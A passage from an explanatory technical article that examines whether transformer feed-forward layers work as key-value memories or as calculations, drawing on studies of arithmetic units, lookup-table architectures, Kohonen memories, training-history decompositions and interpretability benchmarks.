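The rebuilt network is a different network, and the original did fail at addition. But the experiment shows that we can't infer from that failure what the weights contain. A layer can contain most of a calculation without that calculation determining its output, because memorised answers or imperfections in the waves outweigh it. Success on held-out inputs is better evidence, but it is less conclusive in less controlled settings, where new inputs often resemble old ones closely enough for a soft memory to produce correct outputs.

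### Addition in a language model

A calculation like this also occurs in a feed-forward layer of a full-sized language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, even though a table of the answers would need only 144 entries, one for each combination of a month and a number from one to twelve.

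The evidence comes from interventions on the residual stream. At the last token, the stream contains the month and the number to be added separately just before the feed-forward layer in block 18, and their combination just after it. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the stream from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases the model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month.

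They traced the addition to 28 hidden units, about 0.2% of the layer, which the model uses for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. The units form clusters that handle waves of different periods. For example, a wave of period 2 separates odd totals from even ones, and a wave of period 10 tracks the last digit. The small networks have the same components, although this layer is gated and belongs to a model that learned from general text.

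The model's mistakes also suggest that it calculates. On month questions that it answered wrongly, such as some asking for the month twenty months after October, the same copying procedure recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had often done the addition and then failed to turn a number like 30 into a month. That conversion could be a lookup, so the model may use both addition and lookup to answer a single question.

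Disabling hidden units gives similar evidence for arithmetic more broadly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant* identified units that language models share between sums in symbols, in computer code and in word problems. Disabling these units quickly ruined the models' arithmetic, while disabling equally many random units had little effect. Keeping about 100 to 500 shared units in each of the late layers, and replacing the activations of the others with their averages, preserved most of the ability to add and subtract. The shared units matter for many problems in all three formats, so they are unlike the entries of a table, each of which matters for only one problem.

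### A feed-forward layer that really is a table

Researchers have also built language models in which the feed-forward layers can literally become lookup tables. In *MemoryLLM*, these layers do not read the residual stream. Each receives only the original embedding of the current token, before attention has added anything from the rest of the text. In the notation used earlier, a block computes

x′ = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x₀)

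where x₀ is the token's embedding. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each layer can only ever receive 128,256 different inputs. After training, one can compute all the outputs once, store them and never run the layer again. Whenever a token appears, the model fetches the corresponding row.

The stored table has one entry per token, whereas the key-value form has one entry per hidden unit, and the largest model has only about 5,500 hidden units in each layer. A token's row is a weighted sum of many values, and similar tokens draw on similar values. Grouping tokens by their coefficients produced clusters of personal names, places and punctuation marks.

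The stored table is also much bigger than the layers that produce it. For the largest model, it contains about 6.3 billion numbers across 24 layers, compared with about 0.8 billion feed-forward weights. The layers compute their outputs from embeddings until those outputs are stored, and then the model looks them up. Both methods give the same function, so whether it counts as a lookup depends on how the machine carries it out.

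Restricting the layers in this way makes the model worse at predicting text. After training on 50 billion tokens, an ordinary model with 737 million parameters had a perplexity of 19.7 on web text (lower is better). A model of the same total size with token-only layers had 22.1, not much better than the 23.2 of an ordinary model with 265 million parameters. A compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM, gives part of each feed-forward layer access to the residual stream again. With about three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters used in this way, it performed almost as well as the ordinary design. Much of what an ordinary feed-forward layer contributes therefore depends on context, which a table of single tokens cannot use.

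*MoME* (2026) gives the example of the word "python", which can mean a programming language or a snake. A table indexed by token has to return the same row for both meanings, but an ordinary feed-forward layer can respond differently because its input already includes information from the context.

*MemoryLLM* tested what the token-only layers contribute by scaling down their output in a trained model. At half strength, accuracy at predicting the last word of passages in the LAMBADA test fell from 36.1% to 10.9%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 51.6% to 31.7%. On PIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 68.0%. The researchers concluded that the layers matter more for recall than for reasoning.

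The contrast is weaker than it looks. Some of the reasoning scores had little room to fall. On WinoGrande, which offers two choices per question, the model scored only 52.3% at full strength. The results also don't carry over directly to ordinary transformers, because the designers had cut these layers off from the context that most reasoning requires.

Other designs add a table and leave the ordinary layers in place. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such design, Engram. It uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens into row numbers, then fetches those rows from a large table. A gate compares the fetched rows with the residual stream and suppresses them if they do not suit the context. *NGM* (2026) lists several other recent models with learned lookup tables, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

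Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers have no built-in lookup and must "simulate retrieval through computation", using several early layers to recognise a familiar name that a table could supply in one step. This is their reason for adding a table, and it conflicts with the usual reading of feed-forward layers as memories.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much of a model should be a table. Their models were mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative feed-forward layers and use only a few for each token, so most parameters are idle at any moment. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the idle parameters between the experts and the table. The best results came with 20–25% of the idle parameters in the table. Moving too many there made predictions worse, because the model lost capacity for computation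 that depends on context. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, the table improved scores by 3.4 points on a broad test of knowledge and by 5.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which they attribute to early layers having less recognition work to do.

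## Other choices of key and value for the same layer

Engram's designers gave its table a definite number of rows, but an ordinary feed-forward layer has no built-in list of entries. The key-value form derived earlier, the hidden-unit reading, gives the layer one entry per hidden unit. Other exact descriptions of the same layer use different keys and values, and some have hundreds of times as many entries.

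### The second matrix as a memory

In the hidden-unit reading, the keys come from the first matrix and the values from the second. In the output-matrix reading, the second matrix alone is the memory. The key is the whole list of activations an input produces, and the value is the second matrix's output for that list.

The idea is 45 years older than the transformer. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, showed how to store many pairs of vectors in one matrix. To store a key k with a value v, one multiplies every number in v by every number in k. The resulting grid is the outer product vkᵀ, and the memory is the sum of the grids for all pairs:

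M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a query q gives

Mq = (k₁ · q)v₁ + (k₂ · q)v₂ + … + (kₙ · q)vₙ

This is a soft memory in which the match is a plain dot product. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the query k₁ returns exactly v₁, because every other dot product is zero. If they are not at right angles, the result can also include some of the other values, an effect Kohonen called crosstalk.

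Each pair can add to every weight in such a matrix, so no weight belongs to a single pair. In one simulation, Kohonen stored two patterns of 140 points using 4,000 randomly connected memory elements instead of the full matrix's 19,600. A cue that resembled one of the patterns still brought back most of it.

Kohonen built his matrix from known pairs, whereas Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started with the second matrix of a trained feed-forward layer. They treated it as a memory of this kind, which let them edit facts by changing it. They point out that any matrix can store a set of key-value pairs if it maps each key approximately to its value. They also note that this differs from the view of Geva and colleagues, who looked at hidden units one at a time.

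The two-bit parity counter from the previous section shows how the two readings differ. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the inputs, and their values are 1 and −2. The input (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 0) and the output 1, while the input (1, 1) produces the activations (2, 1) and the output 0. In the output-matrix reading, these activations are the keys, and the second matrix maps (1, 0) to 1 and (2, 1) to 0.

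In the hidden-unit reading, the same matrix holds the values 1 and −2. The layer would return −2 for the activations (0, 1), but no input produces those activations because the second unit is never active without the first.

The counter also shows crosstalk. Kohonen's sum for the pairs (1, 0) → 1 and (2, 1) → 0 is 1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (2, 1) = (1, 0). These weights return 2 for the second key instead of 0, because the two keys overlap. The counter's actual weights, (1, −2), correct for the overlap, as does the formula that Meng and colleagues use to find the best-fitting matrix for a set of pairs.

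### The training data as a memory

A third description takes its entries from the layer's training history. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and is trained by gradient descent, which reduces the error through small adjustments to the weights. Each weight multiplies one input number and affects one output number, so its adjustment is that input number times an error signal for that output. The adjustment to the whole matrix is therefore an outer product, eₜxₜᵀ, where xₜ is the input at step t and eₜ is the list of error signals multiplied by the step size.

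If W₀ is the matrix of starting weights, then after T steps

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Apart from W₀, this is Kohonen's sum. For a new input x, the layer computes

Wx = W₀x + (x₁ · x)e₁ + (x₂ · x)e₂ + … + (x_T · x)e_T

In this training-example reading, the keys are the inputs the layer received in training and the values are the error signals for those inputs. A two-layer perceptron contains two such memories, one for each weight matrix.

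The result goes back to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), who proved in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition* that the perceptron, an early neural network, is a case of their method of potential functions. That method classifies a new input by its similarity to earlier ones. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* applies the same algebra to the matrices inside deep networks and notes that none of the mathematics is new.

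In a small example, a layer has one output, starting weights of (0, 0) and a step size of 0.5. The first training input is (1, 0) with the target 1. The layer returns 0, so the error signal is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 and the weights become (0.5, 0). The next input is (1, 1) with the target 0. The layer returns 0.5, so the error signal is −0.25 and the weights become (0.25, −0.25).

For the new input (2, 1), these weights give 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The memory gives the same result, because the dot products with the two training inputs are 2 and 3, and 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.25) = 0.25. The entry for (1, 1) contains the correction −0.25, not the correct answer, 0. If the layer had already answered correctly, the correction would have been zero.

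The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which are common in training language models, rescale the step for each weight separately, so the total change is no longer a sum of these products.

### What the training record can show

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* tested whether this description helps explain the behaviour of small networks. One network learned to classify images of handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 800 units each, and therefore three matrices. It trained for 3,000 steps on 128 images at a time, so the memory for each matrix has 384,000 entries. The researchers recorded every input to every matrix during training. The trained network classified 97% of test images correctly.

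For each test image, the matches with all 384,000 keys were added up by digit. When the network was right, the digit with the largest total was the network's answer in 75.1% of cases at the first matrix, 78.8% at the second and 84.7% at the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total at the last matrix was the network's wrong answer in 60.1% of cases and the correct digit in 20.6%.

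These totals leave out the error signals, which are the values in the memory. When the researchers weighted the matches by the size of the error signals, they saw no consistent pattern. The 75.1% at the first matrix is also weak evidence of what the network learned, because the keys there are the raw images and would be the same for any network trained on them. Only the higher agreement at the later matrices could reflect learning.

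Another network was trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together. For a test image of an ankle boot, the best matches at the first matrix were mostly other ankle boots. At the last matrix, the top three matches included digits. One of these was a 9, which has the same output as ankle boots in this network.

The researchers also tried a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, on Wikipedia text. They gave it a sentence about a warship, beginning "Her principal role was". The best matches were phrases from articles about other warships, such as "Her main battery" and "Her secondary armament". A sentence about a singer's "first hit song" had a similar structure but was not among them. The paper presents these as selected examples and gives no success rate for language.

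In an experiment on forgetting, a network trained first on digits and then on clothing, for 3,000 steps each. After the clothing phase, its accuracy on digits had fallen from 97% to 45%. In the training-example reading, "nothing is forgotten", as the paper puts it, because every entry for a digit is still a term in the sum. Deleting all the terms from the clothing phase would restore the earlier weights and accuracy exactly. The network makes more errors on digits because they now also match many clothing entries. In one case, it classified a handwritten 1 as a 3, the class number for dresses.

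But the trained network contains only the total, not the full training record, and different sets of terms can add up to the same total. In the small example above, a single training step with the input (1, −1) and the error signal 0.25 would have produced the same weights, (0.25, −0.25), so one cannot tell from the weights whether the memory has one entry or two. The researchers therefore say that their analysis does not work for models that have already finished training. They estimate that the record for one attention layer of GPT-3 would take 14 petabytes.

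This key-value form is not unique, since one can also decompose a trained matrix into a more compact set of keys and values. The advantage of using training inputs as keys is that it links outputs to training data. It also implies that if an input is at right angles to every training input, training has no effect on what the matrix returns for it.

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) discuss how common such equivalences are. They describe Kohonen's matrix, transformer attention and several other models with a single formula. The models differ in how they measure similarity and how sharply they separate good matches from poor ones. The paper also includes trained linear layers, which "effectively memorize their experienced error patterns", and compares this memorization with evidence that people often fail to retrieve memories that are still in the brain.

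Like the hidden-unit reading, this equivalence gives no reason to think one network relies on memory more than another, because almost every neural network contains matrices trained by gradient descent.

### Extending the idea to whole networks

The training-example reading describes one matrix at a time. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) derives a similar formula for an entire network. A kernel machine compares a new input with training examples using a similarity function, called a kernel, and returns a weighted sum of the results.

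In Domingos's formula, two inputs are similar if the same changes to the weights affect the network's outputs for both. Their similarity is the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to all the weights, summed over the course of training. The network's final output is its output before training plus a sum over the training examples, where each example contributes its similarity to the input times an average of its error signals.

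The formula is exact only for infinitely small training steps. In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) show that steps of ordinary size add an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. The weights on the training examples also depend on the new input, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine, and they find this dependence difficult to interpret. They also observe that the network's rate of change at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine.

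Domingos describes kernel machines as a method that "simply memorizes the data" and argues that the theorem casts doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations. But training produces the similarity function, so the function already includes whatever the network learned to treat as alike. The theorem also applies to networks with very different abilities. Courtois and colleagues used it to analyse both networks that solved simple tasks perfectly and networks that failed on shapes too different from their training data. It would also cover a network that learns addition modulo 97, if the network trained in small enough steps.

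### A memory of examples one picks

Even the link to training is optional. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that one can describe a layer as a memory of its own outputs on a set of examples. ("MLP" is another name for a perceptron with several layers, and a Hebbian memory is a sum of outer products like Kohonen's.)

Write a(x) for the list of activations that the input x produces, so that the layer computes y(x) = Vᵀa(x). Then choose any inputs x₁ to x_F, and run the layer on them to obtain the outputs y₁ to y_F. The chosen-example reading uses these inputs as keys and these outputs as values. To measure how well a new input z matches each key, first add up the outer products of the activations:

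C = Σᵢ a(xᵢ) a(xᵢ)ᵀ

The match between xᵢ and z is then

match(xᵢ, z) = a(xᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ a(z)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the examples, much as the counter's weights did earlier. Since yᵢ is Vᵀa(xᵢ), the memory returns

Σᵢ yᵢ match(xᵢ, z) = Vᵀ [Σᵢ a(xᵢ) a(xᵢ)ᵀ] C⁻¹ a(z) = Vᵀ C C⁻¹ a(z) = Vᵀ a(z)

which is the layer's own output for z. The proof holds for every z, and for gated layers as well, because it uses only the final multiplication. (Garcia and colleagues divide C by the number of examples and call it the feature covariance. The division cancels out.)

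The only condition is that C has an inverse. This requires the activations of the chosen inputs to vary in as many independent directions as there are hidden units, so there must be at least as many examples as hidden units, with no upper limit on the number of examples.

Garcia and colleagues call the inputs "stored examples", but nothing in the proof requires that the layer ever received them in training, or that anyone trained it at all. The two-bit counter, whose weights came from a formula, illustrates this. With the chosen inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the outputs are 1 and 0. If a₁ and a₂ are the counter's activations for a new input, the matches work out as a₁ − 2a₂ for the first example and a₂ for the second. The memory therefore returns

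1 × (a₁ − 2a₂) + 0 × a₂ = a₁ − 2a₂

which is what the counter computes. The input (1, 0) matches itself with a score of 1 and the other example with 0, and (1, 1) does the same in reverse. This looks exactly like a lookup table with two entries. But the scores always come out this way when the number of examples equals the number of hidden units, so they reveal nothing about the counter.

One can equally choose (3, 0) and (5, 5), which are not even strings of bits. The counter returns −1 and −8 for them, and these two outputs also describe it completely. For the input (1, 0), the matches are 9/7 and −2/7, so the memory returns

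(9/7) × (−1) + (−2/7) × (−8) = 1

The correct parity of (1, 0) is thus a combination of two outputs that are not parities. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) cannot be the two examples, because they produce identical activations, which leaves C without an inverse.

Each row of the following table is a complete description of the same two-unit layer:

| Reading | One entry | The other entry |
|---|---|---|
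| Hidden-unit | Weights (1, 1), bias 0 → 1 | Weights (1, 1), bias −1 → −2 |
| Output-matrix | Activations (1, 0) → 1 | Activations (2, 1) → 0 |
| Chosen-example | Input (1, 0) → 1 | Input (1, 1) → 0 |
| Chosen-example | Input (3, 0) → −1 | Input (5, 5) → −8 |

The table has no training-example row because the counter has no training history. The counter is also an exact memory of its outputs on a longer list, such as all 100 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9. Likewise, one could describe a feed-forward layer of a language model as a memory of its outputs on a million sentences written after its training ended, if the sentences were varied enough.

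### Building a layer from the formula

Garcia and colleagues redescribed layers and also used the notation to design a layer that stores a given set of facts without any training.

Here, a fact links a key vector, such as one for "France", to a value vector, such as one for "Paris". A layer stores a set of facts if its output for each key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value. Language models select their next token by the same kind of comparison. A fact's decoding margin is the gap between the correct value's dot product, or score, and that of a competing value. If "Paris" scores 0.9 and the runner-up scores 0.7, the smallest margin for that fact is 0.2.

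Unlike the theorem, this definition can fail to hold for a layer, but it does not distinguish lookup from calculation. By this definition, a sufficiently wide layer with Gromov's cosine weights stores all 9,409 sums on the 97-hour clock, even though it calculates each one.

The construction fills the input side of a gated layer with random weights, so that each hidden unit multiplies two random dot products. The second matrix is then Kohonen's sum, which pairs each key's activations with the correct value. On average, the match between a stored key and a query is the square of their dot product. Squaring helps suppress crosstalk, since a weak match of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 while a perfect match of 1 stays at 1.

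For F facts whose vectors point evenly in all directions, the smallest margin is, with high probability, at least

1 − c √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of hidden units, d is the length of the vectors and c is a constant. The 1 is the contribution of the correct entry, and the rest is crosstalk. To keep the margin positive, m × d must grow in proportion to F log F. The number of parameters is proportional to m × d, so the layer needs on the order of F log F parameters. Vectors that cluster together raise the requirement.

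No other design could improve on this rate. If each of 1,000 facts can have any of 1,000 answers, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes about 10,000 bits. To hold any set of F facts, a layer with a fixed number of bits per parameter therefore needs on the order of F log F parameters. The construction uses exact numbers, and rounding them adds another logarithmic factor to the number of bits. Facts that follow a rule can take far less space, as the parity counter shows, so this limit applies only to arbitrary facts.

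The best version of the construction adjusts its input weights to the facts instead of leaving them random. In tests with random pairings, it still needed about 6–10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent. An earlier construction needed 10–104 times as many parameters as this version. The new construction shows that a layer can store facts at the best possible rate, but not that trained layers use the same scheme.

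The margin matters more once the layer is part of a transformer, because attention supplies only an approximate key. Garcia and colleagues tested this by surrounding each key with irrelevant tokens. They put trained layers of different widths, each meant to store 2,048 facts, into a transformer block. A layer on its own stored all the facts once its smallest margin was above zero, but the block became accurate only when the margin was clearly larger. In such blocks, the best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as trained layers.

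In another test, they trained a layer with 512 hidden units to link 16,384 book titles to their authors. The layer alone gave the right author for 99.98% of the books. With 32 books per hidden unit, the hidden-unit reading cannot give each book its own entry, but the chosen-example reading can. They then built a one-layer transformer around this layer. Replacing the layer with one that held new authors for 10% of the books updated the model's answers for those books almost perfectly and barely changed its other answers.

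This transformer kept its facts in the layer because its designers put them there. The analysis covers constructed layers in single-block models. How pretrained language models store facts is an open question, according to Garcia, Liu and colleagues in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, their plain-language account of the work.

### Whether some readings are privileged

Some exact descriptions of a layer may still be better than others. The hidden-unit description follows a real division in the layer, because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately. Without an activation function, one could insert any invertible matrix R and its inverse between the two weight matrices, which would change the keys and values but not the output, since (xW₁R)(R⁻¹W₂) = xW₁W₂. ReLU rules out most such changes, because mixing hidden units before applying it generally changes the output.

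Hidden units also have visible effects on the layer's output. The slope of the counter's output changes at sums of 0 and 1, where its units switch on, but not at (3, 0) or (5, 5). A researcher can also switch off a hidden unit and observe the effect, but can't do the same with the entry for (5, 5), because no part of the counter corresponds to it.

This is a good reason to treat hidden units as real parts of the layer, but it does not show that each one stores an item. For example, the units that add numbers modulo 97 are just as real, and none of them stores a sum.

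Training examples differ from the other choices because they caused the weights. Different data would usually have produced a different layer. But the terms of the sum are not separate causes, because each error signal depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps.

In the small example with two training steps, deleting the entry for (1, 0) leaves the weights (−0.25, −0.25), which return −0.75 for the input (2, 1). If the layer had never received (1, 0), it would have answered the other example correctly from the start, so its error signal would have been zero, the weights would have stayed at (0, 0), and the output for (2, 1) would have been 0. Removing an entry from the memory is therefore not the same as removing the example from training. The two are equivalent only when all the entries after a certain step are deleted, as in the experiment with digits and clothing, because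 later examples cannot affect earlier error signals.

There is no such reason to prefer a list of chosen examples unless someone built the layer from those examples, as Garcia and colleagues did. The division into hidden units and the history of training are both reasonable grounds for choosing a list, but they favour different lists. In the digit network, the first gives 800 entries per hidden layer, while the second gives 384,000 per matrix.

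## What was measured inside a trained language model

The algebra gives every hidden unit a key and a value, but neither necessarily has a recognisable meaning. Geva and colleagues looked for such meanings in a trained model. They conjectured that each key detects a particular pattern in the text so far, and that the matching value favours the words likely to come next. Unlike the key-value form, either part of this conjecture could have been false.

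The model is a transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained to predict text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million tokens. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 hidden units with ReLU, so the model contains 65,536 key-value pairs. It is small by current standards, with about a thirtieth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B.

### What activates a hidden unit

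To find out what a key responds to, the researchers ran the model on its training text, one sentence at a time, and recorded the key's activation after every token. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, gives three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". They chose 160 keys at random, ten from each layer, and collected the 25 prefixes that activated each one most strongly. For each key, a single graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes and described any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

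The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly on the surface of the text, such as a shared last word. One key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes", whether the word referred to football players or to replacement equipment. From layer 10 upwards, the patterns were more often based on meaning or topic. The prefixes for one key in layer 16 were all about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

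A second test, which did not depend on human judgement, removed one token from each of the top 50 prefixes for 1,600 keys and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token had more effect than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the annotators' impression that the lower layers depend more on the latest word.

The patterns are often broader than a lookup table entry. Most of the top 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5 end in "press", but their subjects include players who have to press a button, a wrestling move called a gorilla press, and journalists at a press conference. Three of the 25 fit neither of the two patterns the annotator described, and two of those three end in "switched".

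The top 25 prefixes are also a tiny fraction of the prefixes that activate a unit. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates 10–50% of the units in a layer, so an average unit is active on at least a tenth of the text, or roughly ten million prefixes. The top 25 are about one in 400,000 of these. A label such as "ends with 'press'" describes the unit's strongest responses and may not describe the rest.

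Later work suggests that this matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used an automated test of how well examples distinguish one hidden unit from another. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the units scored noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations than from only the highest activations. Over the wider range, a unit's examples tended to form several groups with different themes.

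### What a value favours

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the final vector in the residual stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Values are vectors of the same length, so Geva and colleagues could multiply each one by this matrix too and find the token that scored highest. They then took the prefix that most strongly activated the unit's key and checked whether the highest-scoring token came next in the text. If a unit stores a pattern together with its continuation, the two tokens should match.

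They almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%, or about 140 of a layer's 4,096 units. A token picked at random from the vocabulary of about 268,000 would match only 0.0004% of the time.

That baseline makes the result look stronger than it is, because it treats all tokens as equally common. In English text, "the" makes up about one word in twenty, so a value that always favoured "the" would match more often than 3.5% of the time without storing anything about its key. A fairer baseline would compare each value with the continuation of another unit's prefix, which would keep word frequencies the same.

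Of the 100 values that most strongly favoured their top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued with the favoured token. One value in layer 15 favours "part", and 92% of its key's top prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part", so this unit resembles an entry in a table of common phrases. For another value, which favours "jail", only 4% of the key's top prefixes continue with the favoured word.

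The result for the lower layers is harder to interpret. Reading a value through the output matrix assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every depth. Geva and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive. Values in the lower layers may contain no information about the next word, or they may contain such information in a form that only later layers can use.

### How the entries combine

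Hundreds of units are active at once, so the evidence on single units does not establish what a whole layer does. To study whole layers, the researchers took 4,000 prefixes from text the model had not seen in training and compared the highest-scoring token for each layer's output with the highest-scoring token for each of that layer's values. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens in at least 68% of cases.

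Suppose, for example, that one value gives "cat" a score of 5 and "animal" 4, while another gives "dog" 5 and "animal" 4. If both have a coefficient of 1, the scores add up to 8 for "animal" and 5 each for "cat" and "dog", so the output ranks "animal" first although neither value does.

Most outputs are therefore blends, which is evidence against a literal lookup in which one entry supplies the next word. The layer could still be a soft memory that mixes many stored associations, or it could be calculating, like the layer that adds on a 97-hour clock.

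In the remaining cases, at least one value agreed with the output. The token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single units might have "cached" very common patterns. These cases are the closest their results come to a lookup, and they seem to involve mainly easy predictions. But agreement doesn't prove that the unit determined the output, because many other units were active too.

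A feed-forward layer's own top token also rarely replaced the one in the residual stream. About a third of the model's final predictions were already the stream's top token within the lowest few layers. When a layer did change the top token, the new one was usually a compromise that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. Of 100 such changes at the last layer, 34 were to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to a word distant in meaning, such as from "people" to "same". The researchers guessed that the layer might be suppressing the leading candidate.

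### Values that promote concepts

A follow-up study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), tested that guess on the same Wikipedia model and on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers sampled ten values per layer and asked annotators to find patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens that each value promoted most. One value in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and one in the Wikipedia model promotes adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

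As a control, the study's annotators also examined random vectors whose numbers had the same average and spread as those in the real values. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens of real values fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. Tokens from random vectors thus fitted a pattern about two-fifths as often as tokens from real values, so a count of patterns means little without a control.

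Real values differed more clearly from random vectors in the kind of pattern they produced, so training had evidently given many values a theme. In the Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary contains many names, the random vectors produced no patterns of meaning or grammar. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered 24.9% of the tokens for real values and 4% for random ones.

These themes appeared at every depth, including the lower layers where the earlier study had found no match between keys and values. The output matrix can therefore reveal something about lower-layer values. In GPT-2's least readable layers, however, only about 20% of tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors.

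Themes were harder to see in a whole layer's output, which is the sum of values that the model actually uses, than in single values. When patterns consisting only of punctuation and very common words were left out, just 19.7% of the tokens favoured by whole-layer outputs fitted a pattern in the Wikipedia model, and 11.8% in GPT-2.

To test whether values veto candidates, Geva and colleagues measured how the ten most heavily weighted values in each layer affected the leading tokens. Tokens that rose to first place and stayed there had received a strong push from a few values. Tokens that lost first place had received almost no push in either direction on average, so other tokens had overtaken them. Promotion explained the changes better than vetoes did, except in the last few layers, where some values pushed strongly against the leading token.

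The themes also have some effect on what the model writes. The researchers found ten values in GPT-2 that favour words such as "safe" and "thank". Fixing their coefficients at 3 for all inputs reduced the share of toxic completions from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, but worsened perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3.

A value can have a theme without storing a fact. One that raises the probabilities of "coffee", "tea" and "soda" could help the model recall what someone drinks, or help it predict which kind of word fits the sentence. Themes may matter more in stronger models. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models and found that the better ones have values more specialised by topic.

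### Comparing hidden units with learned features

Many researchers had meanwhile turned away from hidden units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input.

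Both tools are themselves two-layer perceptrons, so each can also be described as a key-value memory with one entry per feature. These entries belong to the tool, which only approximates the model. Researchers train the tool so that its entries will be easier to interpret than the model's own hidden units.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret than a model's own hidden units. It applied SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders, to the hidden units of five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also tested a variant that keeps only the ten strongest activations at each token and sets the others to zero.

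One of the tests measures how well words can describe a feature. GPT-4o reads examples of text that activate the feature, writes a description, and uses it to predict which of 14 further texts activate the feature. Another test, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier on a few features to detect a property such as the sentiment of a text. These are the scores for a middle layer of each model, where 1 is perfect:

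| | Description, Gemma | Description, Llama | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | – | 0.854 | – |
| Hidden units | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten strongest hidden units | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Random transformer | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The hidden units score a little lower than the learned features, but keeping only the ten strongest units almost eliminates the difference on the description test. The researchers conclude that sparse autoencoders and transcoders offer only limited advantages over reading the layer directly.

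The last row of the table, which gives the scores of an untrained transformer with random weights, weakens the claim that ordinary hidden units are nearly as interpretable as a sparse autoencoder. On the description test in Gemma, the hidden units score closer to this random model than to the sparse autoencoder. On probing, the random model beats the ten strongest hidden units in both cases. The margins of error on the description test are also about 0.25 in each direction, which is larger than any difference between rows.

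In the variant with ten units, those units are the easiest part of the layer to describe, but they account for only 16% of the variation in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in Llama's. The sparse autoencoders account for 70% and 59%.

One of the researchers also rated 50 features of each kind, without knowing where they came from, using the ten texts that activated each feature most. Of the 50 hidden units, 36 showed no clear pattern, compared with 35 sparse autoencoder features and 23 transcoder features. Of the other 14 hidden units, six responded to surface details such as particular words, and eight to broader concepts.

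This is far from the earlier finding that every key has at least one pattern, but the two studies used different models and different standards. An annotator in the earlier study needed to find a pattern in only three of 25 prefixes and could list several patterns for one key, while the later rating depended on whether the unit had a clear pattern overall.

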